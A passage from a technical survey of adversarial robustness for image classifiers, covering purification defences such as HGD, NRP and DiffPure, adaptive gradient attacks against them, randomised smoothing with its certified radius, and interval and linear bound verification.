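| HGD | 4.9% | 57.7% | 82.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 13.8% | 51.7% | 81.4% |
| JPEG compression | 38.1% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
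| Total variance minimisation, which drops pixels and fills them in | 30.0% | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| Third place in the NIPS 2017 competition | 19.8% | 63.7% | 83.1% |

The average in the last column is 82%. HGD's result went from the best in the table to no better than the rest, even though the attack used no information about any of the defences. Much of the rise in attack success against HGD came from momentum and resizing, before the blur was added, so HGD's early results were good in large part because the attacks were weak.

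### The neural representation purifier

If a denoiser handles only the perturbations it has trained on, one remedy is to train it on perturbations that transfer well. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, do this with their neural representation purifier (NRP). The training needs no labels, only a fixed VGG network F that supplies image features:

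1. Add random noise to a clean image x.
2. Take gradient steps, within the budget, that push the features of the perturbed image x′ as far as possible from those of x.
3. Pass x′ through the purifier P.
4. Update P so that its output resembles x in features and pixels, and so that a second network, the critic, can't tell it from a clean image.
5. Update the critic to distinguish the two better.

The purifier's loss is

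‖F(x) − F(P(x′))‖ + 0.01 · ‖P(x′) − x‖ + 0.005 · (critic's term)

Because the perturbations target general features instead of one classifier's labels, they transfer to other networks and even other tasks. Naseer and colleagues trained NRP on 25,000 photographs and used it unchanged to clean the input to an object detector. A strong attack at 16/255 cut the detector's score from 59.9 to 8.1, and NRP brought it back to 50.3.

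Dong and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded 31.9% of the time against NRP, compared with 82.6% against HGD and at least 74.5% against the other input-processing defences tested. A purifier trained only to remove random noise did poorly against the same attack, so the choice of training perturbations seems to matter a great deal.

Naseer and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how they trained NRP, trains a substitute purifier the same way, and attacks through it. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate classifier, this attacker succeeded 16.1% or 18.8% of the time, depending on the substitute's architecture, compared with 17.8% for an attacker who ignored the purifier. Knowing about the defence should help more than that, which suggests the ten-step attack made poor use of this knowledge. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) later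 reported consistently higher success against networks protected by NRP, using perturbations made on autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct images.

### DiffPure

HGD and NRP both learn from adversarial examples. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses none. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time:

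1. Mix random noise z into the incoming image x′:

   x(t*) = √α(t*) · x′ + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

2. Run the diffusion model from time t* back to 0, removing the noise in small steps.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

The value α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t goes from 0 to 1, so a larger t* adds more noise. At t* = 0.1, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 measures 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is about five times larger. The noise masks the perturbation but leaves large shapes visible, and the diffusion model can use these to fill in plausible detail.

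With too little noise, much of the perturbation survives. With too much, the shapes disappear as well, and the model may turn a cat into a convincing dog. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of perturbed images closer to that of clean ones. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one, and this bound grows with t*. Neither result gives a noise level that guarantees the right label. (Randomised smoothing, which also adds noise, can use a diffusion denoiser as part of a proof.)

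Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet in their main ℓ∞ tests. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger attack and a shortened cleaning process on CIFAR-10. As t* increased, robust accuracy rose until t* reached 0.2 and then fell, while clean accuracy fell throughout.

DiffPure's first reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 40.93% on ImageNet at 4/255 with a ResNet-50. When Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then passed the resulting images through DiffPure, accuracy was 89.58% on CIFAR-10 and 67.01% on ImageNet, about the same as on clean images.

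### Getting gradients through a purifier

An attacker who accounts for the purifier needs gradients through it. Some purifiers contain steps with no usable gradient, some add fresh noise on every run, and some chain so many network passes that the gradient vanishes or the computer runs out of memory. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on such obstacles. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

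One of their techniques, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real purifier g going forwards but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

An attacker can treat the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, because a purifier's output is supposed to look like its input. The approximation is slightly wrong at each step, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. The same approximation also works against rounding and JPEG compression.

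Attacks on randomised defences can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. If the gradients for a pixel in three runs are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.5, their average of 0.2 gives the attacker the right direction in which to change the pixel's value, whereas the second run alone would give the wrong one.

BPDA works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes this to the large structured changes that purifiers make even to clean images, so treating a purifier as if it did nothing is a poor approximation. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to recover the gradient, but numerical errors can make that gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim replaced the cleaning process with a version that has few enough steps to compute gradients through it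 directly. They then ran PGD with EOT on the full defence.

The table compares robust accuracy in earlier and later tests. PixelDefend is an older purifier that uses a different kind of image generator. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input image.

| Purifier | Dataset and budget | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | ImageNet, 4/255 | 75.2% | 0% |
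| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.93% | 38.71% |

DiffPure still gives some protection, since an undefended network would score about zero. But an adversarially trained network of the same architecture kept 66.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. The small drop on ImageNet is partly reassuring, though Lee and Kim ran only 20 PGD steps there, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

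GDMP's steering raised clean accuracy by about two points but lowered robust accuracy from 38.44% to 24.06%, presumably because it restores the perturbation along with the content. Lee and Kim also tried purification in front of an adversarially trained network. Nie and colleagues had found that this combination helped, but under the stronger attack the combination lowered robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

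A transfer attacker can also put a cleaning model in front of a surrogate classifier. Nie and colleagues built DiffPure from publicly available diffusion models, so anyone can use the same one. The attacker doesn't need to copy the cleaning procedure exactly. When Lee and Kim computed perturbations through a different sampling method from the defence's, accuracy was 46.68%, compared with 44.77% when the methods matched. Both attacks used the defended classifier itself, so a real transfer attack would probably do less damage.

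### Running cost and recent tests

HGD and NRP add one network pass per image, while DiffPure adds many. Nie and colleagues measured 17 seconds for a single ImageNet image at t* = 0.15 on one V100 graphics processor, compared with 0.06 seconds without purification. That is too slow for a self-driving car and makes a busy web service very expensive to run.

The computation required also makes testing harder. An attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per step needs 4,000 passes through the defence for each image. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 processors, starting from just 64 images. Another attempt used about 2,000 GPU-hours. The purifier's output varied so much between runs that it sometimes caused errors on images the classifier otherwise got right, which makes it harder to tell whether an attack has worked.

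Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack slower doesn't make a defence more robust, and gradient attacks on diffusion purifiers are becoming easier to run. *DiffAttack* (2023) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) both aim to make them practical, the second by computing exact gradients with less memory.

The adaptive attacks used to test recent purifiers vary in quality. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new diffusion purifier for images, uses PGD with gradients averaged over 20 runs, much as Lee and Kim recommend. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) instead uses BPDA with averaging because full gradients require too much computation. On images, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA, almost 35 points higher than under Lee and Kim's attack, so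 a good result under BPDA is weak evidence that an audio purifier is robust.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that clean web pages before an AI agent sees them. The attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step, and the paper also checks whether it is strong enough. Running the attack for longer, with a restart, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and by 15 for another, so the original attack had stopped too early on the second. A separate check on ten pages raised the perturbation budget to 128/255, which is enough to turn any page a uniform grey, yet accuracy with the two purifiers was still 30% and 35%. Unless the agents can guess that well without seeing the page, the attack was missing perturbations that would have worked.

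## Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Purifiers such as DiffPure have no proof of robustness, so a better attack can lower their measured accuracy. Randomised smoothing also adds random noise to the input, but a theorem lets the operator compute a certified radius for each image, a distance within which no perturbation changes the answer. The theorem holds regardless of how the attacker found the perturbation, so it covers transfer attacks. However, the radius is much smaller than the perturbations researchers use in transfer attacks.

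### The smoothed classifier

The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when the input has random noise added to it:

g(x) = arg max P(f(x + η) = c), over all labels c, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here η is Gaussian noise. Every colour value in the image gets its own random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

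Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat" and 10% "dog". The smoothed classifier's answer is "cat", even if f mislabels the original photograph. An attacker therefore has to change f's answers on many noisy copies, and a small perturbation shifts the distribution of those copies only slightly.

Researchers commonly use heavy noise, with σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An ordinary network misclassifies most images this noisy, so researchers usually train the base classifier on images with the same level of noise.

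### The theorem

Researchers had already proved guarantees for this method when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a larger one. Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common label under noise, and pB the probability that it returns the runner-up. Then g gives the same label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

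R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. In the cat example with σ = 0.5,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

If the vote were 60% to 40%, the radius would be only 0.13.

The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or a chain of several networks. It also holds for any attacker, including one who has the weights, knows the defence, queries it any number of times or combines any number of surrogates. If the perturbation is shorter than R, g's answer stays the same. PubDef, by contrast, depends on the attacker's surrogates and methods resembling those used in training.

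The operator receives an image after the attacker has changed it, but the certificate is still useful because distance is the same in both directions. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker changed it by less than that, g would have given the original the same label. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the label is right, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

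### Why it holds

With two labels, pB is 1 − pA, so the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise cloud from x to x + δ. The defender knows only that f returns the top label on a share pA of the original cloud. The guarantee must therefore hold even for the classifier that fits this fact and returns the top label least often on the shifted cloud.

That worst classifier is a flat cut through space, perpendicular to δ. It returns the top label on the side away from the perturbation, where the shifted cloud has lost the most mass, and the other label on the side towards it. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart. For the flat cut, the share of the shifted cloud that gets the top label is

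Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the share of noisy copies given the top label from 90% to 61%, so the smoothed classifier still returns that label. The share falls to half at length 0.64 and to 24% at length 1. Any other base classifier with the same pA keeps at least as large a share at each length.

### Estimating the radius by sampling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

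1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 99.9%.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound), treating all the remaining probability as if it belonged to a single runner-up.

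The second step uses fresh copies because the label that won the first vote may have done so partly by luck. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63. With 900 of 1,000 copies, the observed share is the same, but the bound is about 0.867 and the radius falls to 0.56.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the operator can conclude only that pA is at least α^(1/n), at confidence level 1 − α. With α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, this bound is 0.99993 and the maximum radius is 3.8σ. The maximum is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and only about 4.4σ with a million.

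Certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. An operator who only wants a label can use far fewer noisy copies of the image than certification needs. The classifier returns the top label if it leads by a statistically significant margin, and abstains otherwise. With 100 copies per image, prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier labelled 65% of ImageNet images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

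An attacker who can't easily make the service return a wrong label may still be able to make it abstain. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that a limited sample can't establish the winner, even though g's true answer hasn't changed. An operator who needs an answer every time could require a wider margin and accept a smaller radius.

### The radius and the usual transfer budget

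The usual ℓ∞ budget in research on transfer attacks, 16/255, lets an attacker change all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by that much. The ℓ2 norm of such a change is

(16/255) × √150,528 = 0.0627 × 388 = 24.3

This is 38 times the certified radius of 0.64. The largest ℓ∞ budget that the radius covers completely is the radius divided by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) sets out. Here that is 0.64/388, or about 0.4/255, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

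The guarantee still covers many smaller changes. An attacker could change about 26,700 of the values by 1/255 each, or 104 of them by 16/255, and stay within the radius of 0.64. But FGSM and the attacks built on it change nearly every value, so their perturbations fall far outside that radius.

Adding more noise won't close the gap, because the certified radius can't exceed 3.8σ with 100,000 noisy copies. Covering a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 24.3 would therefore take a σ of at least 6.4, which is more than six times the difference between black and white and would obscure almost all of the picture. CIFAR-10 images are smaller, so the usual budget of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of only 1.74. Even so, Cohen and colleagues certified 14% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 1.5.

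Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 or 1 covers much smaller perturbations than the usual transfer attacks use, so it is not direct evidence about accuracy under those attacks. However, the guarantee holds against every attacker who stays within that radius.

### Denoised smoothing

Training a classifier on noisy images is expensive, and an operator who uses someone else's model may not be able to do it. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser D in front of an ordinary classifier and smoothed the combination:

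g(x) = arg max P(f(D(x + η)) = c), over all labels c

Because the theorem allows any base classifier, it also applies to f and D together. The denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the operator added, whereas a purifier such as HGD has to remove a perturbation that an attacker designed. If the denoiser removes the noise badly, pA falls and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

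Salman and colleagues trained a denoiser so that the classifier gave the denoised image the same label as the clean one. On CIFAR-10, this achieved higher certified accuracy than training the denoiser only to restore pixel values. When they had no access to the classifier's gradients, they used transfer between models for defence by training the denoiser on surrogate classifiers, and it also worked on the unseen classifier. They applied the method to image classification services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without access to the underlying models.

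For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% with surrogates. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached about 50%.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, closed that gap by using a public diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise at many levels, which helps even when the images contain only one level of noise. On CIFAR-10 with noise at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly classified 72.3% of images cleaned by a model trained on the full range of noise levels, compared with 60.1% when the model was trained on that level alone.

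The method scales each noisy copy of the image so that its noise matches a level the diffusion model was trained on, runs the model once and classifies the result. DiffPure's many small steps produce sharper pictures, but each step adds fresh noise, and the model may fill in missing details with those of a different object. A single step gives a blurrier image that is usually more faithful to the original, and it is fast enough to repeat for thousands of copies of each image.

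The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The classifier, BEiT, has 88.6% accuracy without noise.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

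The zeros come from the limit on the radius. With 10,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, however robust the classifier is. This limit is 0.8 at σ = 0.25 and 1.6 at σ = 0.5.

The previous best result at radius 0.5 was 57%. Some of the 14-point gain comes from the classifier, which is larger than earlier ones and had more training data. On CIFAR-10, replacing a similarly pretrained classifier with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 55.7%. The diffusion model was less useful at large radii, reaching 13.1% on ImageNet at radius 3, compared with 23.4% for the best method that trained classifiers specially for smoothing. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very heavy, the model generates content from another class.

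### Adapting the classifier, the denoising and the noise

Most of the work since then has tried to reduce the damage from heavy noise. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cleans the image with a diffusion model and then smooths again over a small neighbourhood of the result. Its reported certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 is 53.0%, compared with 36.0% for the best of its baselines.

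#### Fine-tuning on the denoiser's mistakes

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) examines how the denoiser's errors affect the classifier. A diffusion model cleans an image by estimating the noise and subtracting it, so any error in the estimate remains in the image. The classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on, which is called covariate shift. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps, but most random noise produces only mild errors, so the classifier rarely trains on severe ones.

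One training method for randomised smoothing adds random noise to each training image, denoises the result and computes the classifier's loss. It then changes the noise in the direction that raises that loss, and trains the classifier on the resulting images. The procedure resembles adversarial training, but it searches over the smoothing noise instead of the attacker's perturbation. Certification works as before, so the guarantee is unaffected.

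On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 to 56%, compared with 49% with ordinary fine-tuning and 40% without fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is nearly ten points. At radius 0.5, the baseline without fine-tuning reaches 62%, below Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%, because it uses a smaller classifier and was not tested at noise levels below σ = 0.5.

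#### Guided denoising

In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) change how the image enters the diffusion model. The model starts from pure noise and generates a picture step by step, nudging it towards the input at each step. Each nudge passes on a little information about the input, and with it a little of any perturbation. They track the total passed on with tools from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any change to the input can affect a random output. Once the total reaches a preset limit, the nudging stops, and the usual formula for R applies.

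The comparison used 250 ImageNet images and measured the share classified correctly with a certified radius above zero. At σ = 1, Carlini and colleagues' method scored slightly higher than the adaptive method, 62.0% against 60.4%. The adaptive method led by 46.8% to 38.4% at σ = 1.5 and by 32.0% to 26.8% at σ = 2. Much of that lead seems to come from denoising several times and taking a vote, because an older method that does this without guidance came within about a percentage point of the adaptive method at both of those noise levels.

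#### Noise chosen for each image

Low noise gives high accuracy at small radii and high noise allows large radii, so a single σ suits some images badly. Letting the system choose σ for each image is risky, because an attacker's perturbation might change the choice. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the guarantee survives if σ stays constant throughout the certified region. To establish this, they smooth the network that chooses σ as well:

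1. A smoothed estimator picks a noise level and returns a radius within which that choice can't change.
2. A second smoothed classifier uses this noise level to return a label and a radius of its own.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

Both certificates can fail, so each is allowed half of the total 0.1% error. Sun and colleagues formalised their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

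The table gives the best ImageNet figures for several methods. Except in the last row, each entry uses the noise level that does best at that radius, so a row may combine results from two or three classifiers.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
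| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on bad cases (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Diffusion denoiser, noise chosen for each image (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | not given |

The last row is the only one in which a single system covers all the radii, although its results look weak. At radii from 0.5 to 1.5, this system beats an earlier method that also adapts the noise, but the earlier method does better at 2.0. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, a fixed σ of 0.5 did slightly better than the single system at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 (64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%) but certified nothing at 2.0. An operator who cares about only one radius is still better off with a fixed noise level.

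### What the guarantee costs

The first drawback of randomised smoothing is lower clean accuracy. In Carlini and colleagues' test, BEiT's clean accuracy falls by about six percentage points at the lowest noise level and by almost 29 at the highest. At that highest level, its certified accuracy at radius 3 is only 13.1%.

The second is computation. Carlini and colleagues process 825 CIFAR-10 images a second on an A100 graphics processor, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the model as linear near the input. The original theorem does not need this assumption. A radius computed this way is only as reliable as the approximation, unless the calculation also allows for the approximation's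 error.

A certificate from sampling can also be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a certified network that needs no sampling, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. It also argues that reducing the error rate takes many more noisy copies, but this seems overstated. In the cat example with 100,000 copies, cutting the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly depended on the error rate. For most operators, the images that smoothing can't certify at all are a much bigger problem than the error rate.

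### Certifying ℓ∞ robustness in high dimensions

Since the Gaussian guarantee is so small in the ℓ∞ norm, researchers looked for another kind of noise that would give a larger one. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that a very broad class of noise distributions can't do much better. When every value in the image gets independent noise from the same distribution, the largest ℓp radius that smoothing can certify shrinks, for p above 2, at least as fast as

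1/d^(1/2 − 1/p)

For the ℓ∞ norm, 1/p is zero, so the rate becomes 1/√d, as it is for Gaussian noise. With uniform noise, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks faster, like 1/d.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct label. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes a related proof that certifying a useful radius on high-dimensional images requires noise so strong that the classifier becomes trivial.

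Randomised smoothing requires a classifier to cope with random noise much larger than the adversarial perturbations it is certified against. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, while the certified radius is at best around 4σ. For a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 194 and the radius is at most about 2.

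Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If a classifier first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, the averaging halves the noise, so the operator can double σ and get twice the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ radius stays the same as at the lower resolution, because the image has four times as many values, so √d also doubles and cancels the gain.

The limits may be avoidable, because the proofs assume that the defender measures only how often f returns each label under one kind of noise. More information about f can rule out some of the worst-case classifiers. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* describes sampling from a second noise distribution as a possible solution. Such methods need more computation, and one that computes many additional statistics is about 100 times slower than the standard approach. None of the certified accuracies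 above comes close to providing a guarantee at 16/255.

### Resistance beyond the certified radius

A smoothed classifier may withstand perturbations much larger than its certified radius, mainly because the radius is calculated for the worst base classifier that could produce the observed vote, and the actual one is usually different. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case with a one-dimensional input and σ = 1. The base classifier returns label B between −0.61 and 0.61 and label A everywhere else. At an input of 0, noise gives label A 54% of the time, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving the input in either direction makes label A more common, so no perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

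If the base classifier is linear and has two labels, the certified radius is exact, so a perturbation even slightly longer than the radius will change the prediction if it points in the right direction.

A transferred perturbation usually doesn't point along the shortest route to the target model's decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance R, a perturbation of length ℓ crosses it only if ℓ · cos θ is greater than R, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and that route. For R = 0.64 and a length of 24.3, the cosine has to exceed 0.026. That is about ten times the typical cosine between two random directions in an image of this size, but a perturbation made on a good surrogate could well reach it. A poor match between surrogate and target therefore protects the model against only some large perturbations.

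The guarantee holds only within the radius R. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same label probabilities but a smoothed version that changes its answer. Taking more noisy copies can bring the estimate of R closer to its true value but can't certify anything beyond it. Outside the radius, the operator has to rely on tests that a stronger attack might overturn, as with adversarial training or purification.

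*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reports one such test on a system that detects attacks in network traffic. The 2026 study made perturbations on a surrogate built from decision trees and submitted them to the smoothed detector. The detector's measured robustness was higher than its certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap is an artefact, because measured robustness counts only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy counts all inputs and treats abstentions as failures. The certificates also used only 200 noisy copies, which makes the radii smaller than necessary. Finally, a decision tree's output changes in jumps, which leaves PGD no useful gradient to follow, so a surrogate with smooth gradients might have produced a much stronger attack.

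## Certificates from bounds on the network

Randomised smoothing estimates its certified radius by sampling, so it needs thousands of runs per image and has a small chance of being wrong. An operator who has the network's weights can instead calculate how far the network's scores can move when the input changes by at most ε. If the correct label keeps the highest score for every such change, no perturbation within ε changes the answer, including one made on a surrogate. Some methods of calculating these bounds also work directly in the ℓ∞ norm, where smoothing guarantees very little.

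### Interval bounds, worked through

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

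μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Most networks follow a linear layer with a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. IBP applies it to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

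The score for "cat" is h₁ and the score for "dog" is h₂ + 5.8. Without an attack, the scores are 9 and 6.8, so "cat" wins by a margin of 2.2. Now let an attacker change each input by up to ε = 1:

1. The inputs lie in [4, 6] and [3, 5].
2. Their sum lies in [7, 11] and their difference in [−1, 3].
3. After the ReLU, h₁ lies in [7, 11] and h₂ in [0, 3].
4. The cat score is at least 7 and the dog score at most 8.8.
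5. The margin is therefore at least 7 − 8.8 = −1.8.

The bound is negative, so IBP fails to certify the input. At ε = 0.5, the cat score is at least 8 and the dog score is at most 7.8. The margin is at least 0.2, so the input has a certificate.

The bound at ε = 1 is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest cat score with the highest dog score, which can't occur together. The cat score falls to 7 only if the inputs are 4 and 3, and the dog score reaches 8.8 only if they are 6 and 3. The network withstands any ε below 1.1, twice the limit of 0.55 that IBP can certify.

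The error compounds with depth because each layer starts from the box that the previous layer produced, which includes combinations of values that never occur. For example, a layer that rotates two numbers by 45 degrees has weights of ±0.71, so it widens the interval bounds by a factor of 1.41. Eight such layers rotate the input through a full circle and return it unchanged, but the intervals are now 16 times as wide.

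### Linear bounds and splitting into cases

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds the output with linear functions of the input instead of separate ranges, so it remembers that two neurons depend on the same pixels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain how it handles each ReLU. If the ReLU's input z is never negative, the output equals z. If z is never positive, the output is 0. If z can have either sign, within a range from l to u, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses its output between two straight lines:

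αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the example at ε = 1, only h₂ is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 3. Its upper line is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75, which gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75 − 5.8 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 6.55

The lowest value is −0.3, at inputs of 4 and 3. This is much closer to the true value than −1.8, but it is still not a certificate.

A branch-and-bound verifier deals with what remains by splitting the unstable neuron into two cases:

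- If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the margin is 2x₂ − 5.8, which is at least 0.2.
- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 5.8, which is at least 1.2.

Both bounds are positive, so the input has a certificate at ε = 1.

With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Wang, Zhang and their co-authors included the splits in CROWN's fast calculation, which made verification up to a thousand times faster than with standard linear programming solvers. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), their verifier, α,β-CROWN, now also adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations, and it handles functions other than ReLU. It can also split the range of inputs, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network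 Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes it processing tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once on a graphics processor, with bounds that tighten as the pieces shrink.

### "Not certified" does not mean "vulnerable"

At ε = 1.2 the example network is vulnerable. Lowering x₂ from 4 to 2.8 gives "cat" a score of 7.8 and "dog" a score of 8.0. IBP's bound is negative both here and at ε = 1, where no attack can succeed, so a negative bound doesn't show whether an attack can succeed. A verifier that finishes returns either a proof or a counterexample, but on real networks it often runs out of time. Gowal and colleagues count those images as attackable, so certified accuracy tends to be too low.

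Accuracy under attack can overestimate robust accuracy, because an attack may miss perturbations that change the network's prediction. In one of Gowal and colleagues' examples, 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts failed to make a network misclassify an "eight", but exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a "two". The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

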